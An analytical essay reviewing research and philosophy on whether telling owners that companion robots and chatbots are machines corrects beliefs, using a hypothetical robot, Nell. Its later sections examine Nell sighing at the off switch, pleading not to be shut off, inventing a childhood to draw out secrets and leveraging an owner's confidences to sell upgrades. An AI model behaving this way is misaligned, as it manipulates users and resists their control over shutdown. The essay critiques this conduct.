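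Only some of this should apply to Nell. Its face and voice suit a personal story much better than a robot arm does, so an invented childhood might charm its owner. But if Nell mentioned another customer's divorce, he would learn something about hidden operation that was not in any notice, and he might become more careful. With only 25 people in each group, mostly students and university staff, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the stories' content from that of the arm's shape.

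### Text experiments that change only the label

The most direct evidence about adults comes from text experiments. Participants don't see a face or feel a touch that could weaken the effect of the machine label, so the results may overstate the effect the same words would have when spoken by a robot.

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) recruited 492 German university students for an online version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. The replies looked live, but either human volunteers or a language model had written them beforehand. The model wrote its answers as six students it had invented, so the personal stories in them were also made up.

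When all participants thought their partner was human, they felt closer after emotional questions if the model had written the replies (4.48 on a nine-step scale of overlapping circles) than if a human had (3.85). The model's replies contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships, which may explain the difference. A model's made-up account of its life can therefore create more closeness than a person's real one, at least among people who don't know it is made up.

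Kleinert and colleagues then varied the label separately from the true author, using data from 334 of the students. Those who believed they were writing to an AI felt less close afterwards (3.72 against 4.17), a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 1.5% of the variation. They also wrote shorter answers, averaging 182 words against 198. Closeness still grew during the main conversation, by 1.03 points with an AI label and 1.21 with a human one. These gains differ by 0.18 points, which implies that a gap of about 0.27 points already existed before the emotional questions started. More than half of the final difference therefore probably came from what people expected of an AI.

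The paper's title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The evidence for "only" is weaker than the evidence for the label's general effect, because the AI's advantage was not significantly smaller when people saw an AI label (p = 0.155).

In *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT*, Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2025) told people in Germany and Canada that an algorithm had matched them with either a human or an AI as a romantic partner, then showed everyone the same answers, all written by ChatGPT. Among the 307 people in the analysis, those told their match was an AI did not differ significantly from the others in closeness or in interest in love, friendship or sex. They did find the answers less natural, conscious and lifelike.

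Two features of the analysis make this null result less reassuring. Szczuka and colleagues adjusted the comparison for how much people liked the answers, but people gave those ratings after seeing the label. If an AI label makes answers less likeable, the adjustment removes part of the effect the comparison was meant to measure. They also excluded 192 of the 543 people they recruited for failing to say correctly whether their match was human or AI. An experiment on the effect of knowing needs a check like this, but the exclusions also matter to anyone designing a notice, because more than a third of people got a basic fact wrong minutes after reading it.

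The label seems to matter more when people want comfort. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, studied replies to people who had described an emotional situation. Kleinert and colleagues report that AI replies did better than human ones until people realised where they came from, and then did worse. A news release from the researchers' university, USC, says that recipients felt less heard once they learned that a message was from AI.

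Matan Rubin and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2025 from nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote every reply, but people found the replies more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as human. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, rather than understanding. This suggests that a machine label should reduce the perceived empathy of "I felt so sad for you" more than that of "that sounds exhausting". A disclosure meant to correct false claims of an inner life should do roughly that. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note mixed results in the wider literature. In some studies people find social behaviour from AI unfulfilling or inappropriate, while in others they respond to it in meaningful ways.

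An older experiment, from 2019, measured how disclosure affected people's behavior. Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had nearly 700 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Bots that people took for humans got more cooperation than human players did. Telling people they were playing with bots removed that advantage, and they remained suspicious even as the bots kept cooperating.

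### Two ways to read a fall in closeness

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that the disclosure reached people, so they did not test delivery. The experiments cover the other four steps very unevenly, and none tests memory beyond a single session.

| Experiment | Partner | Step or reaction measured |
|---|---|---|
| van Straten and colleagues, 2020 | Robot | Noticing and brief memory (recall questions); belief |
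| *Transparent robots* | Robot | Belief (anthropomorphism); closeness and trust |
| *The wizard and I* | Robot | Belief (autonomy, anthropomorphism); closeness and trust |
| Szczuka and colleagues | Text | Noticing and brief memory (naming the match); closeness |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Text | Taking it into account (length of answers); closeness |
| Yin and colleagues | Text | Feeling heard |
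| Rubin and colleagues | Text | Perceived empathy and support |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | Online game | Taking it into account (cooperation) |

Closeness is not one of the five steps, and a drop in it could mean either that the disclosure worked or that it did harm. Suppose 100 owners of a robot like Nell rate their closeness to it from 0 to 10. Forty believe that it misses them when they are out, and their average is 7. The other 60 don't, and their average is 5. The overall average is 5.8. The company then tells all 100 that the robot has no feelings, and the overall average drops to 5.0.

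Perhaps the 40 stopped believing that the robot missed them and their closeness scores fell to 5, while the other scores stayed the same. The disclosure would then have removed exactly the closeness that depended on a mistake. Or perhaps all 100 people felt 0.8 points less close because the announcement was cold and spoiled their evening. The average would again be 5.0, but the disclosure would not have corrected anyone's mistaken belief.

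Researchers can distinguish these cases only if they measure each person's beliefs as well as their closeness to the robot. In the 2020 robot experiment, beliefs changed greatly but closeness hardly changed, so most of the children's closeness probably didn't depend on thinking that NAO had feelings. The results in *Transparent robots* look more like a correction, because the fall in anthropomorphism statistically accounted for falls in closeness and trust. This is weaker than experimental proof because the researchers randomly assigned the disclosure but not the beliefs. Children who liked the robot less for some other reason may also have described it as less humanlike.

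Kleinert and colleagues' label effect is harder to describe as a correction, because some of the people told that their partner was an AI were reading a human's words, and the effect did not significantly depend on who had written them. People may have been reacting sensibly to what they had been told, but they may also have been applying a general dislike of AI. When closeness does not change, the reason is equally unclear. The attachment may never have depended on a false belief, or people may have missed the notice.

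In a better experiment, researchers would ask robot owners, before and after the disclosure, whether they think the robot misses them, whether it is recording and whether anyone else can hear. A comparison group would hear an equally dull interruption about something else, like the remarks about colours that van Straten and colleagues used. Both groups would then face a choice in which the facts matter, such as whether to tell the robot a secret or pay $600 because it says it is afraid of forgetting. The disclosure would have worked with little downside if the owners who heard it became more careful with secrets and money but enjoyed the robot's company as much as before.

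Even a genuine correction can hurt. A lonely man who stops believing that Nell misses him understands Nell better, but he may feel worse. The researchers would therefore also need to measure his loneliness and mood, and ask whether he is glad that someone told him.

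## How disclosure holds up over months of attachment

The experiments on labels and disclosures mostly lasted less than an hour, but Nell's owner may live with the robot for years. He will probably never doubt that it is a machine, but he may grow attached to it and become less sure that it feels nothing. Most of the evidence on these two changes comes from chatbots, since hardly anyone has owned a talking humanoid for long.

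### People who know and become attached anyway

Chatbot users rarely need a label to know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), about 1,500 people discussed a policy with a chatbot. Of the 509 who saw no notice beforehand, 98% still knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI, but 29.5% wrongly reported having seen an AI label. So a company can't prove that its notice got through by asking customers whether they remember it.

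Knowing that a companion is artificial does not prevent attachment. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that users attached emotional significance to conversations they knew to be artificial. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes owners who mourned the discontinued home robots Jibo and Kuri on social media while fully accepting that they were machines. The paper also cites a four-year study of 19 families with a reading robot for children. Eighteen families kept the robot after the children had outgrown it, and went on charging it and displaying it at home. This does not show that they thought the robot had feelings, since families keep old teddy bears too.

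### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

The most informative long experiment used text chat. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of one language model by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity. The warm versions joked, expressed emotion and claimed to have had personal experiences, much as Nell's persona does. The cold ones were formal and distant. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each chatted with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

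| What participants in the four-week trial reported | Warm versions minus cold ones (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | 7.4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 |
| The AI was more like a friend than a tool | 14.5 |
| AI seems conscious | 11.0 |
| AI really is conscious and has feelings | 4.9 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and faster with the warm versions. Most of that growth came in the last week, which may be partly because the study was ending and they were about to lose daily access. The warm versions had no measurable effect on participants' emotional or social health.

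The most important result for disclosure is that a month with a warm version raised belief in AI consciousness by 4.9 points relative to a month with a cold one. A single conversation made no significant difference (0.9 points). Participants knew they were chatting with an AI, so a notice about machine status could not have corrected this, as with the children who met Robovie. Nell's owner could agree on the first day that Nell has no feelings and be less certain by the sixth month, after hearing every evening that it missed him. The shift in the trial was small, though, and most participants still thought at the end that AI is not conscious. A text experiment also can't establish whether a face and warm skin would enlarge the shift.

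Speech might also make a difference, but the evidence for that has weakened. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices. The first version, from March 2025, linked the voices to less loneliness and less emotional dependence. The revised version reports no significant effect of voice or conversation topic. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, whereas a robot's owner could easily spend hours with it.

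Average results may also hide effects on the people who matter most here. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either chatted daily with a companion chatbot or played word games for 21 days. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. But people who wanted social connection anthropomorphized it more, and those who anthropomorphized it more reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. A man who buys a robot as a partner is likely to be more like these participants than like the average one.

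### Replika's users lose a partner they knew was software

Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) reported that the companion app Replika had 2 million users, of whom 250,000 paid for a subscription. For $69.99 a year, users could make the chatbot their romantic partner. In 2023 the company removed erotic conversation. According to Berzuk and colleagues, the outcry led the company to post suicide prevention information, and it eventually restored the feature for users whose relationships had begun before the change.

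*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of people whose AI companions had changed or disappeared. Users often felt that the companion was no longer the same individual. They reported distress at the separation, depressive symptoms and grief, which they described in terms of death. Some exported their old conversations and tried to rebuild the character on another service. None of the studies was a randomised trial. The review also can't establish how common such grief is, because distressed users are the most likely to post online or volunteer for an interview.

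These users needed to know that the company could change their partner's character overnight. A notice that Replika was an AI would not have prepared them for that. Nell's maker could likewise replace the robot's language model in an update, leaving the owner with a robot that looks the same but has a different personality. The maker should tell him this before he buys the robot, while he can still choose a different one.

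### What children heard when Moxie shut down

Moxie was a talking robot about a foot tall, with large green eyes and the voice of a boy of about eight. The company Embodied designed it to teach children social skills and sold it to tens of thousands of American families. In December 2024, Embodied told customers that it was closing and that every Moxie would probably stop working within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024).

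Embodied's *Closing FAQs* told parents that an investor had withdrawn and that Moxie could not work without the company's servers. To help parents explain this to their children, Embodied supplied a letter from the "G.R.L. (Global Robotics Lab)", the organisation Moxie comes from in its fictional backstory. Staying within the story may have been kinder to a six-year-old, but it meant that the company was still using the fiction when a child had most reason to ask what Moxie really was.

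Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* covered videos of confused and crying children saying goodbye to their Moxie robots. Yang and colleagues found 11 such videos and showed clips from four to 72 American adults. One participant objected that the company had programmed Moxie to "more or less simulate death". The adults split almost evenly over whether the service should have to continue, and some wanted robots that keep their basic functions offline. According to Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?*, the servers ran until 30 January 2025, and owners who had installed a particular update by then could connect their Moxie to their own server.

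The videos are poor evidence of what the children believed, because a child can cry over a robot that she knows is a machine. The survey recorded only what adults thought. A shutdown can also look like death without anyone intending it to. In *It was Tragic* (2025), people who watched an industrial robot move as it switched off associated the movement with dying, though the researchers questioned them only immediately afterwards.

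### The argument that reminders can backfire

In February 2026 the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that legally required reminders that users are talking to a chatbot, such as those in New York and California, may fail or even do harm (University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*).

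People in relationships with chatbots already know what their companion is, the two researchers point out, so a reminder gives them no new information. They argue that it may even strengthen the attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding increases closeness, so a reminder draws attention to what makes confiding feel safe. It can also hurt users who take comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't human, and somebody who already feels isolated may feel more alone. In the most extreme cases, the researchers fear, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They cite the final message of a young person who had wanted to join a chatbot in its reality.

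Some parts of this argument have better support than others. There is plenty of evidence that users know they are talking to a machine and become attached anyway. The claim about confiding fits Kirk and colleagues' trial, in which people were comfortable sharing personal information even with the cold versions. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) reports that one participant felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because they had no one else. But that participant was sad without a mandated reminder, so the example doesn't show that reminders would make such people sadder. The fear about suicide rests on a single case, which justifies caution but can't establish what role a reminder would play.

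People feel safe confiding in a machine because they think it won't tell anyone, but Nell's microphones record what its owner says and a technician can listen. A reminder that mentioned the recording would undermine that sense of safety.

No trial of the legally required reminders appears to have been published by early December 2026, so their effects on distress and dependence remain unknown. The two researchers call for studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best (Michigan State University, 2026). Kirk and colleagues' findings hint that tone matters. Among people who chose to say goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the month, 15.8% of those with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% of those with the other versions. A warm companion that suddenly switches to legal wording may have a similar effect.

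### The case for reminders

The case for reminders is stronger when they give people information they have forgotten or never knew. In the policy experiment, telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive. That was a single notice in a text chat, and only 79% of the people who received it recalled it correctly, compared with 98% for the plain AI label. Still, it suggests that when Nell offers her owner the $600 memory upgrade, "This is a sales offer from the company" would be more useful to him than "I am not human".

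A companion may also claim an inner life every day. People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described AI companions that expressed needs and made them feel responsible for the companion's well-being. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. A company's one-time notice that the companion has no needs is at a disadvantage if the companion then expresses needs repeatedly. Kirk and colleagues found that beliefs about consciousness shift over a month, which is consistent with this.

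How much comfort a reminder would put at risk also matters. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students, in which only those who texted another person became less lonely. Texting a supportive chatbot did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports on research covering two years that found that seeking emotional support from an AI companion can draw people away from important human relationships. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among users who have few social contacts and turn to AI companions for support.

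These findings weaken the objection that reminders would spoil something valuable, but they don't remove it. The students were not necessarily isolated, and people who are already unhappy may seek out companion chatbots. A user can also be worse off overall and still depend on the chatbot to get through a particular night. On balance, the evidence counts against repeating "I am not human" on a fixed schedule to adults who know it, but much less against occasional reminders about feelings, recording or money, especially if the company can pause them while a user is in distress.

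### Why people stop noticing repeated notices

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. People who live near a railway eventually stop noticing the trains, and people who see the same pop-up every day close it without reading it. In 2015, Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, but it dropped less if the warning kept changing how it looked. A robot's spoken reminder that it is a machine is harder to overlook than a warning on a screen, but an owner can learn to ignore speech too.

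Suppose that Nell reminds its owner once a day that it is a machine. He has a 90% chance of noticing the first reminder, and is 5% less likely to notice each later one than the one before. By the thirtieth day his chance of noticing is down to about 20%, although he will have noticed about 14 of the 30 reminders by then. With these invented figures, reminders lose most of their effect within a month but are still of some use. If they were more frequent, he would start to miss them sooner.

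Varying the wording of the notice should slow habituation, but tying it to an event should help more because the notice then carries information. If a light comes on only while Nell is recording, the owner learns something each time, but would soon stop noticing a light that was always on. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a version of this for text chats, in which a program monitors the conversation and interrupts when it detects a manipulative pattern. Some users must write a reply to the program's question before they can continue. This prevents them from clicking the warning away, but it would be exhausting if the program interrupted often. Such a program would also have to follow everything the owner and Nell say to each other, and the owner should know about this additional monitoring.

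### Sexual intimacy and the timing of a notice

In most conversations, a notice that the partner is a machine takes a few seconds of attention. During sex, it could ruin the experience and might not work. *Flirting With or Through Media* (Szczuka, 2022) explains and tests the sexual interaction illusion model, which describes how sex with a machine can come to feel like sex with a living partner. Awareness that the partner is artificial normally works against this illusion. But as people become aroused, their attention narrows to gratification in a kind of "tunnel vision", and they stop questioning the partner's artificiality. They have not forgotten it, so the awareness should return as the arousal fades.

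Some earlier research fits the model. In an experiment Szczuka describes, aroused men found a range of sexual activities more attractive than unaroused men did and gave less weight to ethical concerns. In a study of erotic chatbots, most participants recognised that they were writing to a bot even when it imitated a human, and became aroused anyway. In another experiment, heterosexual men rated women as more attractive than sex robots when asked directly, but the difference disappeared in a test of their automatic reactions.

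Szczuka's own test did not confirm the central prediction. She had 257 heterosexual men listen to flirtatious messages from what they were told was either a voice assistant or a woman speaking through a computer. Some of the men had first seen or read something sexual to arouse them. Arousal had no clear effect on how attractive they found the speaker or how much more they wanted to hear. The men were more interested in further messages from the voice assistant but found the human more attractive. A few recorded messages are very different from a robot that someone can touch, so the model could still be right about sex robots, but for now it is a plausible hypothesis with little direct evidence.

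If it is right, the best time for a notice is before intimacy begins, while the owner can still think about what he hears. He should also decide then whether the cameras may run and whether anyone may connect remotely. His consent would mean less during sex, when he is paying the least attention to consequences. A routine reminder then would interrupt him, and he would learn little from it. But if a camera comes on or a technician connects, Nell should stop and tell him immediately, because he had not agreed to that.

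After sex, he is likely to remember without help that Nell is a machine. If he is lonely, a reminder then may make him feel worse. A simple way to delete whatever the sensors stored might be more useful to him. The company should also keep Nell from selling him anything just before, during or just after sex, because a notice that the $600 upgrade is a sales offer is least likely to protect him then.

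### People with dementia and young children

The owner has heard the robot's reminder that it is a machine so often that he no longer notices it, but his mother may have forgotten every earlier one. Each reminder could be news to her, and perhaps upsetting if she has spent the morning enjoying the company of a woman she believes is her son's friend. Carers face this difficulty when people with dementia ask after a dead husband and grieve again at every answer.

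A permanent visible sign may suit her better than a spoken correction, because she can check it whenever she is unsure. Her son could also introduce Nell as a robot each Sunday and switch off the persona while she visits, so she hears nothing about a brother or a childhood by the sea. None of these steps would tell her about the microphones in a way she could retain. Whoever makes decisions for her needs to know about them, unless her son turns the recording off.

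Care homes were using robots long before lifelike humanoids went on sale, and the best-known is Paro, a furry robotic seal. In 2017 Wendy Moyle and colleagues published a trial with 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. For ten weeks, residents had regular sessions with Paro, sessions with an identical seal with its robotic functions turned off, or their usual care. Residents looked at and talked to the working seal more than the inactive one. In video recordings, those with Paro also showed more pleasure and less agitation than those receiving usual care, though a standard agitation scale showed no difference. The trial measured mood and behaviour, so it doesn't show how many residents took the seal for a live animal, or whether telling them otherwise would have changed anything.

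New York State's Office for the Aging has been placing ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot that looks more like a lamp than a person, in older people's homes since 2022. The office has reported large drops in loneliness among users. Those figures don't show whether users came to believe over the months that ElliQ cared about them, which a test of lasting disclosure would need to measure.

Young children's understanding is unstable for a different reason, and it usually improves. Yang and colleagues summarise research suggesting that children are more sceptical than adults assume, but readily believe in unfamiliar things they meet in real life, especially when those things make them happy. An entertaining robot in the living room meets both conditions, so a parent may do better to explain it at bedtime, with the robot switched off, than in the middle of a game. The explanation also has to change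 as the child grows. A four-year-old may need to hear that the robot is not alive, while an eight-year-old can understand that a company runs it and might one day turn it off.

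## Whether affection from a known machine is deceptive

Suppose a robot named Nell says "I missed you" when its owner comes home. He knows that Nell is a machine, so the greeting can be dishonest only about Nell's inner life. Philosophers disagree about whether such a remark deceives him, and about whether that would be wrong. The disagreement is clearer in three other cases: Nell sighs when he reaches for the off switch, tells him about a childhood by the sea, and one night begs him not to switch it off.

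### Sparrow on loving a robot dog

Sony advertised its robot dog AIBO as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), the philosopher Robert Sparrow replied that AIBO only imitated emotions, and that giving such robots to lonely old people as companions was misguided and unethical.

Sparrow argues that companions share experiences, and a robot has none to share. He also thinks that love and grief are appropriate only towards certain things. A person may fittingly feel for a robot only what he might feel for a car, a wristwatch or an antique settee. To love a robot as one loves a living pet, he must believe that it loves him back. If he denies believing this, Sparrow concludes that he holds the false belief subconsciously. Sparrow thinks people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately. He accepts that some self-deception does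 good, but thinks the duty applies when a delusion leads someone to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship.

Sparrow blames the manufacturer more than the owner, who may merely be foolish. A company acts wrongly if it intends the delusion, and perhaps also if it foresees it and sells the robot anyway. He compares this to connecting aged grandparents to a virtual reality machine that convinces them they are dancing and skiing while they lie in a drab nursing home. He expects most people to reject this even if the grandparents learn the truth and want to stay connected. He does not object to a robot that people enjoy as a toy.

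The weakest step in Sparrow's argument is the inference that a person who loves a robot holds a hidden false belief about it. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whose work Danaher summarises, argue that emotional cues trigger reactions directly, without any false belief. Sparrow could answer that years of devotion differ from a momentary reaction. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial offers him slight support, because the warm chatbots nudged people towards thinking that AI is conscious. But most participants still thought AI was not conscious, so attachment doesn't seem to require that belief.

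Sparrow also claims that love for the wrong object adds nothing to a life. This claim doesn't depend on what the owner believes, but it seems too strong. A man Nell comforts after a bad day has gained something, even if a friend would have been better.

### Care and one-sided bonds

Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey (2021) put more weight on harm. They warn that a robot's looks and behaviour can create an illusion of sentience, which encourages misplaced trust and leads people to use robots to look after the vulnerable. They suggest legislation and a way of assessing sensitive uses. On this approach, a robot's "I missed you" could be harmless to a man with many friends but harmful to one whose sister stops calling because he seems to have company. UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026) similarly complains that robot dogs for people with dementia may give relatives an excuse to stay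 away, but grants that such a toy can benefit someone with advanced dementia.

One objection comes from nursing. Berzuk and colleagues cite scholars who point out that people want a nurse to behave well whatever she feels. A nurse who says "lovely to see you" at the end of a double shift does the patient no wrong, even if she doesn't mean it. This is a good defence of a care robot, but the company sells Nell as a partner, and people expect partners to mean what they say.

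A bond can also be a problem because it runs in only one direction. *Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark, Scheutz and colleagues, 2022) lists one-sided emotional bonds among the risks of attachment, along with deception and influence that the person doesn't notice. When Nell asks for $600 for a memory upgrade, its owner worries about disappointing someone he cares about, while Nell has nothing comparable to lose. That imbalance exists even if he believes nothing false, so the affection can be exploitative without being deceptive.

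People also have one-sided bonds with singers and novelists, mostly without harm. But a robot can adjust what it says to one person's loneliness, which a singer can't do. Law and colleagues recommend rethinking what relationships with robots are, rather than ending the attachment, so that people can keep some of the benefits.

### Danaher on judging a robot by its behaviour

Danaher defends the opposite view, which he calls ethical behaviourism. His partner cannot look into his mind to check that he loves her, so she has to rely on what he says and does. He argues that if behaviour is good enough evidence between people, it should be good enough for robots. He answers the objection that people, unlike robots, have living brains by pointing out that some people with hydrocephalus lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave much like everyone else, and nobody dismisses their feelings. His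 claim is about what people are entitled to believe when they decide how to treat something, and he takes no position on what feelings are.

Danaher thinks a user should respond to a robot's affection as genuine if it is consistent and complete enough. A single signal isn't enough. Painted eyes, for example, don't show that a robot can see. On this view, "I missed you" isn't automatically deceptive when a robot says it.

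However, Nell's greeting gives its owner no evidence that it feels anything, because he knows the company instructed it to say those words. Suppose he thinks there is a 1% chance that Nell can feel anything. Nell would say the words whether or not it felt anything, so hearing them 300 times should leave his estimate at 1%. Nobody gave such instructions to a dog that runs to the door. This objection doesn't depend on Nell's lack of a brain, so the hydrocephalus example doesn't answer it.

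Danaher could reply that the instruction explains only the greeting, and that the owner should look at everything else Nell does. That makes his view less convenient for companies than it first appears. He says a robot that shows affection but also acts against its user's interests may be a false friend. Nell listens to a man talk about his divorce and then uses what he said to sell him an upgrade, so by Danaher's test it may be a false friend.

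Berzuk and colleagues add that he underestimates the danger of robots that seem more capable than they are. Someone who believes Nell understands and cares about them may trust its advice too much.

### Affection as a performance

Perhaps the owner doesn't need to decide whether the affection is genuine, because he is taking part in a fiction. *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023) compares robots to puppets and ventriloquist's dummies. In Nell's case there would be a machine, a figure that the machine presents, and a character who grew up by the sea. The owner talks to the character while remaining aware of the machine. When the character says "I missed you", he is no more deceived than an audience is when an actor claims to be the prince of Denmark.

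AIBO's owners seem to have thought this way. On an online forum they described the robot's moods and their affection for it, yet 75% of their posts also contained words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer". Clark and Fischer also explain how most of the children who met Robovie could say both that it had feelings and that a person could sell it. The two answers are consistent if the first was about the character and the second about the machine. On this account, an owner's emotions can be real, just as a viewer's can be when a fictional character dies. In one experiment, about a fifth of the students who watched a sad clip from *Steel Magnolias* cried.

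Eng, Yam and Gray (2023), in *People treat social robots as real social agents*, object that visitors to a haunted house know the werewolf is an actor and scream anyway. They describe an experiment in which people had to switch off a robotic cat, knowing that this would erase its memory and personality. When the cat asked, "You are not really going to switch me off, are you?", people apologised to it or bargained with it. In their reply, *On depicting social agents* (2023), Clark and Fischer say that a good depiction produces such reactions, as when Clark shouts warnings at characters in crime films.

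Their reply explains the reactions well enough, but it makes the theory hard to test, since immersion and belief can look the same from outside. Asking people may not help. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, suspects that people's reports of such thinking would be incomplete or inaccurate.

The comparison with theatre also has limits in Nell's case. Clark and Fischer acknowledge that the people who control a robot are harder to identify than a puppeteer. A theatregoer can find out who wrote the play, but Nell's owner can't tell whether a line is meant to please him or to keep him subscribed. His mother, who thinks Nell is a woman, never agreed to the pretence as a theatregoer does.

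### Dishonest anthropomorphism and consent

A middle position starts from the fact that human-like cues can influence people who know they are dealing with a machine. Margot Kaminski and colleagues proposed a principle of "honest anthropomorphism" for robots, and *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019), by Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger, classifies the ways of breaking it and the resulting harms. Human-like features automatically trigger expectations that a company can exploit. Whether the owner would say that Nell has feelings therefore matters less than whether its human-like behaviour gets him to do things he would not do if he considered only the facts. Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they differ from people.

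Danaher objects that the category combines pretending to have a capacity with hiding one. He considers hiding one much worse and calls it betrayal, because someone who thinks the camera is off will be less careful. The distinction is useful, but a false show of fear can also make someone less careful, in this case with his money.

The category also risks being too broad, since a receptionist robot's smile works on people's reflexes too. Danaher bases his definition of deception on work by Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, which suggests a limit. If a friend asks what you think of his poem and you say "you must have put a lot of work into it", they consider the answer evasive but not deceptive, because it stays within the norms of the conversation. A robot's "I missed you" could be a similar courtesy, unless the company uses it to get money, time or secrets out of the owner.

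Berzuk and colleagues argue that he can consent to all this when he buys the robot only if he understands the facts and is able to act on them. In one experiment they cite, people knew they could stop a dull task at any time, but almost half kept going when a robot pressed them. They also compare robot companies to bars. Customers choose to drink, but bars still have a legal duty to take steps to protect them, because bars profit from something that weakens their customers' judgement. Nell's company similarly profits from an attachment that makes the robot's owner easier to persuade.

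### The sigh, the childhood and the plea

None of these writers discusses Nell, so the table extends their arguments to it.

| Position | Sigh at the off switch | Childhood by the sea | Plea not to be switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Wrong if the company can foresee that he will take it as real | Acceptable as entertainment | Wrong on the same grounds as the sigh |
| Sharkey and Sharkey | Harmless unless it adds to an illusion of sentience | Harmful if it wins misplaced trust | Harmful if he or a visitor becomes distressed |
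| Law and colleagues | Influence he may not notice | Strengthens a one-sided bond | Takes advantage of that bond |
| Danaher | Acceptable if it fits the rest of Nell's behaviour | False, however Nell behaves | Acceptable only if Nell consistently acts as though being off matters |
| Clark and Fischer | Part of the performance | Part of the performance | A performance that makes a real request |
| Leong and Selinger | Dishonest if it is there to delay him | Dishonest if it is there to draw out secrets | Dishonest |

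Nell's childhood story is the easiest to judge factually. No amount of consistent behaviour can give Nell a brother, so even Danaher would have to call the story false. An owner who knows that and enjoys it is like someone reading a novel. The story becomes a problem when Nell describes a lonely winter by the sea and the owner responds by talking about his divorce. He has revealed something true in return for something invented, and the company stores what he said. Berzuk and colleagues cite a robot that got people to reveal intimate information by first sharing "secrets" of its own. They suggest limiting misleading features to matters with little relevance to what the user is consenting to. The company could let the owner write the backstory himself and stop Nell from using it to prompt confidences.

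A stricter proposal would rule out the story almost entirely. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, rank machines from 0 to 3 by what they claim about themselves. A vacuum robot that claims nothing is at level 0. A level 1 robot has human-like features but says it is just a robot. A level 2 robot implies intentions of its own, as when a reading robot tells a child, "I learn so much when you read to me!" A level 3 robot claims emotions, desires or a lasting self. Babel and colleagues would allow level 3 only in rare cases of absolute necessity, such as talking someone out of suicide.

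Nell's plea and "I missed you" are at level 3, and the childhood probably is too, so the rule would prohibit most of what the company sells. That seems excessive for an adult who has asked for a fiction, though the rule sensibly makes the company justify each claim. Babel and colleagues also concede that a robot that is open about its lack of agency may not work as a companion.

The sigh is harder to regulate because it contains no claim the owner could check or contradict. The best evidence of its purpose is its timing. Sighing at random moments only makes a robot lifelike, but if it sighs only when someone reaches for the switch, it is putting pressure on that person.

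The plea is the hardest of the three to defend. A theatre audience can grieve for Polonius without having to do anything about it, but Nell asks its owner to leave on a machine with live microphones. Even if the fiction excuses Nell's fear, it doesn't excuse a request for real action. And if Nell's memory is safe on the company's servers, he loses nothing by switching it off, so the plea also misleads him about the consequences of doing so.

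The plea also puts the owner in an awkward moral position. Sparrow (2020) argues in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* that people can show morally significant vices in how they treat robots. In his earlier paper, he held that nobody can be kind to a robot. If both claims are right, the owner may show cruelty by ignoring the plea but can't show kindness by giving in to it. The company could avoid putting him in this position by having Nell say goodnight instead.

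### What a calibrated statement would say

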